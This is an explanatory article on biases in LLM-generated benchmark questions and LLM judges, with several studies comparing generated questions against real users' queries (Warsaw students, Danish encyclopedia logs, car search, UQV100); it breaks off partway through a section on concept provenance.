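# Biases in LLM-written benchmark questions and LLM judging, and how human annotation checks them

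## How language models write and score benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the results, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. For decades, people wrote the questions and correct answers, and they often graded the responses when a simple rule could not. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated an LLM benchmark between January 2022 and August 2026. Of the papers from the first eight months of 2026, 51% included test material that a generative model had helped produce, 40% used an LLM to score answers, and 25% did both. People scored answers directly in fewer than 5%.

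Researchers use language models to write and score benchmarks mostly because it is cheap. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model can generate a question in 23 seconds for half a US cent. But the models' biases affect the results. Models tend to do better on tests they wrote, and an LLM judge (a language model that scores, ranks or labels answers or documents in place of a human) can favour an answer for its length or its place in the prompt. To check for these biases, people usually label some of the same items by hand, and researchers compare their labels with the model's.

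### One item from source to ranking

Suppose a university library wants to choose among several AI assistants that answer questions about its lending rules. Under one rule, a borrower must return a recalled book within seven days. A test writer turns this rule into the question "Someone has recalled my book. How long do I have?" and records "seven days" as the answer key. Each assistant answers the question, and a judge compares each answer with the key and marks it right or wrong. A program averages each assistant's marks over all the questions and ranks the assistants by their averages.

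Writing benchmark questions by hand takes considerable labour. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) uses 19 report requests from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared evaluations of search systems. TREC's assessors read the relevant documents in Chinese, Russian or Farsi, then wrote an average of 10 to 20 factual questions with correct answers for each request, without help from an LLM. An LLM can do a similar job when given a document and prompted to write a question and its answer. A question written this way is a generated question. An authentic question is one that a person asked, or reports having needed to ask, to meet a need of their own. The assessors' questions fall between the two because people wrote them, but on assignment.

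Some generators start from a description of the ability to be tested rather than from a document. In Yuan and colleagues' method, the LLM first lists attributes to vary and ways of making questions harder. It then writes a question, a rationale and an answer, checking each part as it goes and starting again if it finds an error. The same model then answers its own question several times. If its most common answer conflicts with the key, it compares the two lines of reasoning and keeps one. This check misses any mistake that the model makes every time, and the answer keys were slightly less accurate than those of human-annotated benchmarks. Even so, the scores of 21 LLMs on the generated test correlated at 0.969 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a human-annotated benchmark of language understanding.

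Other teams have people do the final check. For *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a benchmark of question answering from documents, a model drafted the texts. Human reviewers then checked, among other things, that the answer followed from the supporting documents and that an LLM could not give it from memory alone.

Scoring a multiple-choice answer doesn't require a human or LLM judge, because a program can check whether the letter matches the key. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that 81% used exact matching for at least part of the score. Exact matching fails on the library question because it would reject "you have a week from the recall", which is correct but worded differently from the reference answer. Human graders used to score such answers, and LLM judges now often do. According to *LLJ Cards*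 (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a team usually picks its criteria, tries out judge models and prompts, settles on one set-up, runs it on every case, and reports how well the scores correlate with a reference of the team's choosing.

### Random error and bias

Suppose one of the assistants would answer 70% of all possible lending questions correctly. Its score on a 100-question test would vary depending on which questions were sampled. The standard error, the typical size of that variation, is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. With 10,000 questions, it falls to 0.46 points. Generating 10,000 questions costs about $50 at the price Yuan and colleagues report, so this kind of error is now cheap to reduce.

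Bias is error that consistently pushes scores in the same direction, and adding more questions doesn't reduce it. Suppose an assistant answers 70% of questions correctly, and the judge passes one wrong answer in ten. The assistant will score about 73% whether the test has 100 questions or 10,000. The larger test only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number. Ordinary significance tests account for random variation but don't correct this bias. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

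How much a bias matters depends on what the score is for. If the library is deciding whether an assistant is good enough for students to use, the absolute score has to be right. If it is choosing between two assistants, only their order has to be right. A bias that affects all systems alike mainly distorts absolute scores, while one that varies between systems can reverse a ranking. For example, if two assistants have true scores of 70% and 60%, and the judge passes one in ten of the wrong answers from each, they score 73% and 64%. Both scores are too high, but the order is still right. If the weaker assistant instead writes long, confident answers and the judge passes half of its wrong ones, it scores 80% and ranks first.

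### Pointwise, pairwise and rubric judging

In pointwise judging, the LLM scores one answer at a time, say from 1 to 5. In pairwise judging, it compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods. Pairwise judging can detect small differences that separate scores don't show, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, from 10 pairs for 5 systems to 1,225 for 50. Pointwise judging needs only one score per answer, but the scores are less stable because they are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

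Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs-as-Judges* that scoring answers individually and comparing them in pairs are not interchangeable. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first when comparing them directly. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. A published ranking can therefore depend partly on which format its makers chose.

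A rubric breaks the verdict into written criteria. For the library question, it might award one point for the seven-day limit and another for explaining when the seven days begin. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists rubric scoring among the common ways of prompting LLM judges in medicine, alongside rating scales that describe what each score means. Explicit criteria may help. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) cites educational studies in which LLM scores matched human scores reasonably well on structured tasks such as short-answer marking. It adds that much less is known about LLM judging outside such settings.

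In any format, the judge's prompt may include a reference answer. In a small test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the standard prompt and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. Current models are far better at mathematics, but reliance on a reference still matters when a model wrote the answer key, because errors in the key become errors in the verdict.

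### Search tests and RAG

Search researchers use a form of benchmark called a test collection, which consists of documents, queries and relevance labels. A relevance label is a grade for how well a document meets the need behind a query, which matters more than the query's wording. *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009), a textbook chapter, gives the example of someone who wants to know whether red wine lowers the risk of heart attack more than white wine does. A page that contains all the query's words but does not address that question is not relevant.

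Two measures recur below. Hit@5 is the share of queries for which the first five results include at least one relevant document. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) also accounts for each document's relevance grade and position. Its common form divides each grade by log₂(position + 1), so a document of grade 3 counts 3 in first place and 1.5 in third. It then divides the sum of these values by the highest sum any ordering could reach, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

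LLMs have also taken over part of the relevance labelling. According to *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024), Microsoft researchers found GPT-4's relevance labels as accurate as those of crowd workers, and announced in May 2023 that they were using GPT-4's labels to train the Bing search engine.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves passages from a document collection and an LLM writes an answer from them. The library's assistants would probably work this way. An evaluation has to cover both retrieval and writing, because good writing cannot make up for retrieving the wrong passage. Each item in *LIT-RAGBench* therefore contains a question, its answer, documents that support the answer and documents that do not. Some trials withhold the supporting documents to test whether the model responds that it cannot answer.

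RAG also provides an example of the difference between absolute and relative error. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) reports higher scores on its generated questions than on human-made datasets, possibly because the relevant passages are easier to find, but argues that the questions can still be used to compare systems. It acknowledges that the comparison could also be biased, because a retriever picked the source documents for the questions and a system with a similar retriever might have an advantage.

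### Measures of agreement

To find out whether a judge can stand in for people, researchers have both label the same items. The simplest measure is the share on which they agree, but some agreement comes by chance. If a human and a judge each mark half of all answers correct, at random, they will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts this. With observed agreement of 0.80 and chance agreement of 0.50,

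κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

A kappa of 0.6 means the judge's agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a negative kappa means it is worse.

Kappa measures agreement on individual items. To compare rankings of whole systems, researchers usually use a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau. If human labels rank four systems A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, the two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on B and C, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Tau is coarse with so few systems, and it treats swapping the bottom two the same as swapping the top two, which would change the winner. Kappa can also be low when tau is high, because a judge may err on many items and still rank the systems correctly if its errors affect all of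 them evenly.

### From Cranfield to LLM judges

Human-built test collections go back to the 1950s. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) traces them to the librarian Cyril Cleverdon, whose first large collection, Cranfield I, held 18,000 papers. Each of its 1,200 questions had one target paper, and a search succeeded if it returned that paper. Modern tests work the same way when they generate a question from a document and check whether the system returns that document in its top five results (Hit@5). For Cranfield II, Cleverdon took about 200 recent papers and asked each paper's author to write the problem it addressed as a question, then rate each of the paper's references from 1 to 5 for relevance to that question. Students then checked all 1,400 documents against every question. TREC, which began in 1992, used collections far too large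 for that, so its assessors labelled only the documents that at least one participating system had ranked near the top.

Model-written tests came much later. An important early example was the 2022 work on model-written evaluations by Ethan Perez and colleagues, which Yuan and colleagues group with generators that still relied on existing benchmarks or on designs specific to one task. A year later, Zheng and colleagues published the first systematic study of LLM judging. They wrote 80 two-turn questions by hand and built a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and voted for the better reply. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. For a two-way choice with chance agreement of one half, 80% agreement corresponds to the kappa of 0.60 worked out above. They also identified several possible biases in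 the judges.

Both practices spread fast, as Wang's counts show:

| Year of first submission | Benchmark papers | With model-generated material | With LLM scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 160 | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| 2023 | 861 | 37.6% | 18.0% |
| 2024 | 2,735 | 49.5% | 28.0% |
| 2025 | 5,277 | 52.5% | 35.9% |
| 2026 (January–August) | 5,734 | 51.3% | 40.3% |

The share of new benchmarks that use LLM-generated material has levelled off at about half, while the share that use LLM scoring is still rising. These figures should be read with care because an LLM also coded the papers. Wang checked by hand whether a sample of 100 papers belonged in the collection, and 99 did, but did not measure how accurately the LLM had coded their designs. An error rate of 5% could account for the small recent changes in generated material, but not for the rise in LLM scoring. Over the whole period, 77% of the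 papers that combined generated material with LLM scoring also used human-written or real-world material, so combining the two does not necessarily mean that a model scores answers to a test it wrote itself. *PaperMind* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about scientific papers, is a typical mixed case, in which LLMs helped to draft questions and answers and later scored responses. Bean and colleagues, whose expert reviewers read the papers themselves, found lower shares, 31% for LLM-generated data and 17% for LLM judges, in a collection that stops at 2024 and covers only leading conferences.

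Human checks have not kept pace with the use of LLM judges. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found that under 1% used LLM judges before 2023, compared with 46% in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. In 2025, 16% of the papers compared the LLM judge with human ratings, about a third of those that used one. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) found a lower rate in research on how well text generators estimate their own uncertainty. Of the 67 papers it examined, 61 used an automated judge, most often an LLM, to decide which answers were correct, and 14 of those 61 tested the judge against people.

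## How generated questions differ from the questions people ask

People ask questions because they need something, whereas a generator usually starts from a document and writes a question that the document answers. Suppose a university library has one web page on renewals, one on recalls and one on borrowing microfilm from abroad. If a generator writes five questions per page, a third of the test is about microfilm, even though students ask about renewals every day and about microfilm perhaps once a year. Students also ask things that no page can answer, such as whether the library has received the fine they paid this morning.

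Two sums express the difference. The probability that a generator produces the question q is

P(q) = Σ P(d) × P(q | d),

where the sum runs over the documents, P(d) is the probability of picking document d, and P(q | d) is the probability of writing q with d in view. For people, needs take the place of documents:

P(q) = Σ P(n) × P(q | n).

Generators tend to give documents similar weight, but most of the questions people ask come from a few needs. A writer who can see the document also knows its details and vocabulary, including terms that someone looking for the information may not have met yet. A question that no document answers has zero probability in the first sum.

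*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares generated questions with students' own questions for MiNIonek, a chatbot that answers students' questions about timetables, scholarships and procedures at a mathematics faculty in Warsaw. Google's Gemini Notebook, with its default settings, generated 1,851 questions from 165 web pages and PDFs. Before the chatbot launched, the researchers surveyed enrolled students, asking for questions they had recently needed answered. After removing duplicates, they had 322 questions from 89 students.

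### Length and phrasing

The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, and the students' questions averaged 6.8. A randomly chosen generated question is almost always longer than a randomly chosen student question. A typical generated question is "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote questions such as "Session end date?" and "Timetable?"

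The gap is even wider in car search. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues, 2026) compared 118,098 generated queries with 15,304 that shoppers had typed into Autotrader UK, an online car marketplace. The generated queries averaged 17.6 words, while the shoppers' queries averaged 4.8 and had a median of 3. Shoppers typically typed queries like "BMW 330i", and nearly half of their queries had two words or fewer, compared with under 1% of the generated ones.

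Hiring people to write the queries did not close this gap. Queries from nine annotators on the same project averaged 14.3 words, and only 0.4% had two words or fewer. The annotators averaged 9.5 words when they wrote freely and 15.0 when they worked from a card describing a shopper and a list of requirements. A good part of the difference comes from writing to a specification, which people do in much the same way as models. Human-written benchmark questions are therefore not necessarily closer to real use.

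The length of people's questions also depends on where they type them. Customers who contact support at Wix, a website builder, explain their problem in sentences. *WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) reports a small difference in median length, with 19 tokens (words or pieces of words) for real customer questions and 24 for generated ones.

Generated questions tend to be more specific than real ones, even where length differs little. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared generated questions with those people had asked two of a software company's chatbots. The generated questions were more technical and focused, while the real ones were often general or vague, even after an expert had filtered them. LLMs are also more specific when they play customers in a conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic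 Tasks* (2026) reports that a simulated customer may open with a full name, an email address and an order number, where a real one just asks for help with a return. The extra detail makes the task easier. AI agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, though the simulators were also more patient and cooperative than people.

### Intent and sources

Two annotators sorted the Warsaw students' questions by the task behind each one, then applied the same categories, unchanged, to the questions Gemini Notebook generated. Class schedules account for 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones. The academic calendar accounts for 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones. The share of questions about internships is four times as high in the generated set as in the students' set, and the share about thesis procedures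 is five times as high. The top three categories make up 59.0% of the students' questions and 37.3% of the generated set.

To test whether sample size could explain the difference between the students' questions and the generated ones, Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions and compared each sample's category shares with those of the full generated set. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. The samples differed from the full set by 0.016 bits on average, while the students' questions differed from it by 0.203 bits.

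Students' questions also concentrate on fewer pages. An annotator could match 165 of them to a source, and those lead to only 53 sources. The academic calendar alone answers a quarter of them. The 1,851 generated questions come from 165 sources (the repeated number is a coincidence), but this comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a larger set of questions can reach more pages. It is fairer to compare shares. The top three sources in each set account for 44.4% of the students' questions and 15.1% of the generated ones. Real traffic is probably even more concentrated, since the researchers had removed duplicate questions.

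*WixQA* spreads its generated questions exactly evenly, with one for each of 6,221 help articles. About a third of those articles record features that Wix does not offer, so about a third of the generated questions come from them, however rarely customers ask about those features. In Cohen and colleagues' set of 200 real customer questions, 27% needed more than one article for a full answer. None of the generated questions did, because each came from a single article.

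### Questions that no page answers

The Warsaw annotators found no static source for 157 of the 322 student questions (49%). Some depended on the student's own circumstances, some needed live data, and some were too ambiguous to match to one document. A chatbot with access to the timetable system could still answer some of these questions, and it could deal with some of the ambiguous ones by asking what the student meant, so they are not all unanswerable.

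Questions on the topics students asked about most were the least likely to have a static source. Only 47% of the questions about class schedules and 30% of those about syllabi and electives had one, whereas every question about the academic calendar did. A generated set contains no questions without a source, because each one is written from a passage in a document. It therefore cannot test whether the chatbot declines, asks a follow-up question or refers the student to the office when it should. Withholding the supporting documents, as LIT-RAGBench does, fills only part of this gap, because the questions are still written from documents, and nobody would write "Did my fine go through?" from a document.

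### Choosing a retriever in Warsaw

Kucia and Gawlik then tested three retrievers on both sets, using only the 165 student questions that had a source. Dense retrieval turns the question and the documents into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. Sparse retrieval, here BM25, matches exact words. The hybrid configuration combines the two. The ChromaDB and Qdrant databases store the vectors.

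| Retriever | Hit@5, generated | Hit@5, students | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (ChromaDB) | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Dense (Qdrant) | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid (Qdrant) | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

The hybrid retriever leads by almost five points on the generated questions. On the students' questions, it found the right page for 87 and the dense retriever did so for 90. That difference is too small to show that hybrid search is worse, but there is no sign that it is better. Hybrid search probably does better on the generated questions because a long question gives BM25 many words to match, while a short one gives it hardly any. A team that relied on the generated questions would choose the hybrid retriever and wait eight times as long for each search as with the fastest option. Much of that delay comes from the database, since hybrid search takes 1.7 times as long as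 dense search within Qdrant.

The absolute scores should be interpreted as carefully as the ranking. Kucia and Gawlik also scored a trivial baseline that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages. Its Hit@5 is 0.233 on the generated questions and 0.545 on the students' questions, where it matches the best retriever. The baseline has an unfair advantage, because someone has to know what students ask to pick the five pages. But its score shows that a Hit@5 of about 0.5 is not evidence of retrieval skill when requests are so concentrated on a few pages.

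All three retrievers scored 29 to 37 points lower on the students' questions than on the generated ones, even though fewer of the students' questions were about obscure pages. The gap also appears within individual categories, in six of the seven largest that both sets share. The exception is class schedules, where a student's broad keyword leads straight to the main schedule page, while the generated questions are so elaborate that the retrievers do poorly on them.

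The study covers only one faculty and one generator with its default settings. The students were filling in a form and expected no answer, which may have made them terser than they would be with a working chatbot. Each respondent contributed between three and four questions on average, but the significance tests treat all the questions as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger than the published intervals. Only one annotator labelled each question, apart from a joint review of those that touched on several procedures, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would have chosen the same source. These weaknesses make the exact category shares uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for a drop of 30 points.

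Van Elburg and colleagues also found that RAG systems scored lower on the human questions than on the generated ones in all four of their datasets. *WixQA* reports a similar difference in retrieval, measured by an LLM judge's estimate of how much of the reference answer appears in the retrieved articles. With BM25, the score is 0.73 on customers' questions and about 0.95 on generated ones. With a dense retriever, it is 0.81 and about 0.97. The retrievers are therefore eight points apart on customers' questions but only about two apart on generated ones, where both are close to the maximum score. The two sets of questions differ little in length, so brevity cannot be the main cause of the lower scores on customers' questions. The need to combine several articles is a more likely cause.

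### Routing at the Danish national encyclopedia

Production logs avoid the weaknesses of a survey. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compares 1,000 real queries from the logs of lex.dk, the Danish national encyclopedia, with three sets of 1,000 generated queries, each in a different style. GPT-5.2 wrote the first set from encyclopedia articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, then rewrote each of those queries as a keyword phrase for the second set and as a conversational question for the third.

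| | Real | Raw GPT-5.2 | Keyword rewrite | Conversational rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median words | 5.5 | 19 | 6 | 14 |
| Single words | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Keyword style | 40.4% | 39.7% | 94.8% | 4.8% |
| Well-formed sentences | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |
| With a question mark | 29.8% | 85.5% | 10.6% | 98.7% |

The raw queries are far too long and often carry instructions, such as a request to answer yes or no and justify it briefly. The conversational rewrites are almost all complete questions, while most real queries are not. The keyword rewrites are close to real queries in median length, but nearly all of them are keyword phrases, whereas real traffic mixes single words, fragments and full questions. They are also more detailed than real queries, for example "impressionism French painting 19th-century style" compared with a real user's "Human anatomy".

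The encyclopedia's designers had to decide when to use an LLM before searching. In the slowest method, HyDE, an LLM writes a hypothetical answer and the system looks for articles that resemble it. This took an average of 96 seconds per query in the test set-up, compared with 37 seconds for plain hybrid search. The designers could use HyDE for every query, or they could use a cascade, which tries hybrid search first and uses an LLM only if the search returns no documents.

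On real queries, the cascade is both faster and better than running HyDE on every query. An LLM judge gave the cascade's answers an average of 4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.94 for HyDE. On the keyword rewrites, HyDE leads by 0.14. It also leads slightly on the raw queries, and the two policies are about level on the conversational ones. A team that tested on keyword rewrites would therefore have chosen the policy that was slower and worse for its actual users. The keyword set gives the most misleading result even though its median length is nearly the same as that of real queries, so matching length does not ensure that generated queries behave like real ones in a search.

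Hussain and Nielbo draw a starker contrast, saying that over 90% of searches seem to need an LLM when judged by generated queries, but only 27.8% of real ones do. These figures measure different things. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid search returned nothing. On the generated sets, hybrid search returned documents for 62% to 79% of queries, so it returned nothing for 21% to 38%, a range that includes the real figure. The figure of over 90% appears to reflect how many generated queries the LLM-assisted methods could cover. HyDE does add more on the keyword rewrites, where it raises coverage by 33 points over hybrid search, than on real queries, where it raises coverage by 14.

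The mismatch also affected trained routers, programs that read a query and choose a search method for it. Hussain and Nielbo trained several on a mix of real and generated queries, nearly three quarters of them generated. The best router sent over 90% of 5,000 new real queries to HyDE. Training on real queries alone helped only a little, so the generated data was only part of the problem. Whether a query needs help depends largely on whether the encyclopedia has a matching article, and the query's wording does not show that.

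Two features of the set-up favour the cascade. First, hybrid search counts as successful if it returns any document. Its coverage of real queries falls from 72% to 57% if only documents that the judge rated at least 4 out of 5 for relevance count. Second, the encyclopedia suits keyword search because its users mostly look up names and topics. On a site where people describe problems, HyDE might help enough to justify using it.

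### Personas, categories and real examples

One remedy is to ask the generator for more realistic questions. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets a tester list kinds of users and questions, each with a description and a probability. For every item, DataMorgana draws one option from each list, adds a random document and asks an LLM for three candidate question-answer pairs. It filters out those that break the instructions and keeps one of the rest. For the library, it might draw "first-year student", "short search query" and "wording unlike the document's", add the page on recalls, and produce "book wanted back deadline".

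DataMorgana's question categories and personas make its questions more varied. In 2,019 questions about coronavirus papers, a plain prompt produced 573 different grammatical patterns in the opening words, and DataMorgana produced 1,248. On a measure of how rarely word sequences repeat, the plain prompt scored 1.52 and DataMorgana 2.54. Most of that increase came from the question categories. Without them the score dropped to 1.78, and without the personas it dropped only to 2.48, partly because the tool had 32 combinations of question categories and only four personas.

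But Filice and colleagues measured only how varied the questions were, and more varied questions can be less realistic. In a second test, they used Wikipedia passages for which they also had questions from real users. On the same measure, the real questions scored 2.59, the plain prompt 2.66 and DataMorgana 3.02. Real users repeated one another's phrasing more than the model did with the plain prompt, and DataMorgana widened the gap. The real questions were the most varied in meaning, however, and DataMorgana came closer to them than the plain prompt did. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) reviews earlier research that also found more varied syntax in LLM queries than in human ones, along with different evaluation results.

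Tools that control question categories also need a source for the category probabilities, and Kucia and Gawlik object that such tools still rely on assumptions about future traffic. *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes a shared evaluation of RAG systems whose test set used seven ways of classifying questions and four personas (novice, expert, researcher and journalist). The test set was meant to be diverse, which is reasonable for a competition with no real users, but a library could learn little about its own students from that mix. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) offers a better argument for personas. One query per information need cannot represent a diverse population, so it makes sense to test how a system handles a range of users, including those who search badly. For that purpose, the personas need not appear in the same proportions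 as real users.

Ventirozos and colleagues tested whether personas make generated queries more like real ones. They generated car queries with nine kinds of prompt, fitted a statistical distribution to the meaning vectors of each set, and computed its divergence from the production queries, where lower is closer. The plain prompt scored 902. Personality traits alone made the match slightly worse (927), as did instructions to use adjectives such as "reliable" (945). Demographic profiles lowered the score to 894. Instructions to use noun phrases and fragments in the proportions that an older study had found in web searches lowered it to 842, and combining them with personality and adjectives lowered it to 813, only 10% below the plain prompt. This improvement also has a drawback, because when the model compresses a query, it more often drops a constraint that the answer key still contains.

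The same experiment shows how the choice of human reference can mislead. Ventirozos and colleagues trained a small model on each generated set to turn queries into search filters, then scored the models on the annotators' queries. Models scored higher when their training set resembled the annotators' queries (rank correlation 0.80), while resemblance to real users' queries was only weakly related to the score (0.35). A generator can therefore do well in a human-checked test by imitating annotators instead of users.

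Another option is to show the generator real queries, which has had mixed results so far. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) describes a generator of scientific search queries that retrieves human-written queries and uses them as examples. In a blind comparison of 150 of its queries with human ones, evaluators called 78% of the pairs a tie and split nearly evenly on the rest. Queries that an LLM wrote without these examples had too many constraints and too formal a tone. The Danish prompt for GPT-5.2 also included real queries as style examples, but the generated queries still had a median length of 19 words. That prompt also required self-contained queries and set structures such as comparisons and lists, which may have outweighed the examples. Evaluators who see one pair at a time in a blind comparison can judge whether a query looks natural, but not whether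 the whole set leaves out a topic such as the academic calendar.

Weighting addresses that last problem. If p is the share of a category among authentic questions and s is the system's score on generated questions in that category, the weighted score is

S = Σ p × s,

summed over the categories. This needs only a rough count of what people ask about. Kucia and Gawlik did not try it, but their results suggest that it would repair little of the damage in Warsaw. Scores fell within most categories, so correcting the mix of categories would leave most of that fall in place. The academic calendar has no generated questions and thus no score to weight. And no weighting can represent the half of the students' questions that lack a source.

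### Generated sets as coverage tests

Generated questions are spread evenly across pages, which makes them a poor sample of traffic but useful for finding pages that a system fails to retrieve. The students' questions in Warsaw did not cover at least 112 of the 165 sources used for the generated questions. A page on a rare scholarship may get one question a year, but the chatbot still needs to be able to find it. Collecting enough authentic questions to check every such page would take years, while Gemini Notebook covered them at almost no cost.

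Generated questions also allow controlled comparisons that logs rarely offer. In *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?*, Fensore, Dhole and colleagues (2026) used DataMorgana to vary a question's wording and its complexity separately. They measured retrieval by mean average precision, which is higher when the source document appears nearer the top of the results. It was 0.56 when a question used the document's own vocabulary and 0.20 when it used different words, while complexity made much less difference. A developer can use such a comparison to decide what to fix. The approach works better with broad categories than with fine ones. When two annotators checked the finest categories, they agreed only 28.6% of the time, even counting near misses, so a score for one narrow type of question may not measure exactly that type.

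A failure on a coverage test is more informative about short questions than a pass. If a retriever can't find the recall page from a long question based on that page, it probably won't find it from "recalled book" either, although the class schedules in Warsaw show that there are exceptions. For short questions, Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 authentic questions before launch and comparing them with the generated set. If half of 100 questions had a source, as in Warsaw, a Hit@5 of about 0.5 would have a standard error of 7 points. That is precise enough to detect a 30-point drop, but not to choose between two retrievers that differ by five points.

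## Generated questions that draw on the answer

A generated question can match real ones in length and topic but still contain words that a real user wouldn't know before finding the answer. Suppose a student needs a book that the university library doesn't own, and the library's page on how to get one is titled "Interlibrary loan". A student who has never used the service might type "get book from another library". An LLM given the page will probably write "How do I request an interlibrary loan?", which is much easier for a search system because it contains the page's title.

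People who are about to search know what they need and what they have already learned, but not what is in the documents they will find. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* calls this limit the information-access boundary. A query crosses this boundary when it includes an answer-side concept, a term that its supposed author would probably learn only from the documents they are looking for.

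In one of the study's examples, a friend is worried about their health after visiting Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person given this situation might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". An LLM wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". Prions are the misfolded proteins that cause the disease, and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease is its human form. The description doesn't contain these clinical terms, and none of the people who wrote queries for it used them. Medical pages do use them, so the LLM's query may well find good pages, but it poorly simulates a search by someone who hasn't read those pages yet.

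### Human and LLM query variants

Researchers can make this comparison because a test collection called UQV100 holds many people's queries for the same information needs. It has 100 backstories, which are short descriptions of a situation. Crowd workers read a backstory and wrote the first query they would try, without seeing any documents. The 263 workers wrote 10,835 queries, or about 108 per backstory.

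Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?*, gave the same backstories to GPT-3.5 and asked it for queries that a range of users might write. GPT-3.5's best set contained only 18.7% of the human queries, even when the researchers ignored punctuation, word endings, word order and common words such as "the". The two sets overlapped more in the documents they retrieved. Of the relevant documents that either set ranked in its top 100, 71.1% appeared in both. In the top ten, the overlap was 43.7%.

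Alaofi and colleagues concluded that LLM queries could potentially help choose which documents assessors should label. But the human queries brought almost twice as many different documents into the top ten, partly because there were more human queries and partly because each added query contributed more new documents. The researchers also warned that people might still write queries that are missing from the human set. With more workers, some of GPT-3.5's queries might have appeared there.

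Asking a model the same question many times is a poor substitute for asking many people. *Query-Gen-LLM* (Zendel, Al Lawati and colleagues, 2025) describes five ways of generating queries for 12 backstories with eight models. For two of them, the researchers asked the model to act as a single searcher and write its first query, repeating the request 50 or 100 times. They dropped both methods because the queries varied little in wording and differed greatly from human ones. For the three methods they kept, they asked for varied queries within a single request. They compared the results with human queries, which ADM+S, the research centre behind the work, describes as two sets collected five years apart. They still concluded that LLMs could not yet replace human searchers in this kind of research.

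Measures of overlap and variety show that LLM queries differ from human ones, but not why. In the mad cow example, fewer than 2% of workers used the word "affect", and none used the clinical terms. Both word choices are unusual, but only the clinical terms suggest that the writer already knows the answer.

### Sorting concepts by origin

*The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* separates the two cases with a method called concept provenance. A program breaks each query into concepts, which are words, phrases or names reduced to a standard form. It then checks each concept against the rules below in order and assigns it to the first zone that fits.

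| Zone | Rule |
|---|---|
| Backstory-supported | The backstory contains the concept or a close paraphrase |
| Human-central | At least 10% of the workers on this topic used it |
| Human-tail | At least one worker used it, but fewer than 10% |
| Generic | It is too common to distinguish one document from another |
| Answer-side | It is among the 200 most characteristic terms of the relevant documents and appears in at least two of them |
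| Unassigned | None of the other rules fits |

Because the order matters, a concept can reach the answer-side zone only if it is missing from both the backstory and every worker's query. The intrusion rate of a query q is then

I(q) = (answer-side concepts in q) / (all non-generic concepts in q).

A query with five non-generic concepts, two of them answer-side, has a rate of 40%.

The researchers generated 77,004 queries for the 100 UQV100 topics, using eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They tried five prompts. Three gave the model only the backstory: a plain prompt, one that told it to write as an expert, and one that told it to avoid concepts the backstory didn't support. The other two were controls that deliberately gave the model information about the answer, either excerpts from relevant documents or those documents' ten most characteristic terms.

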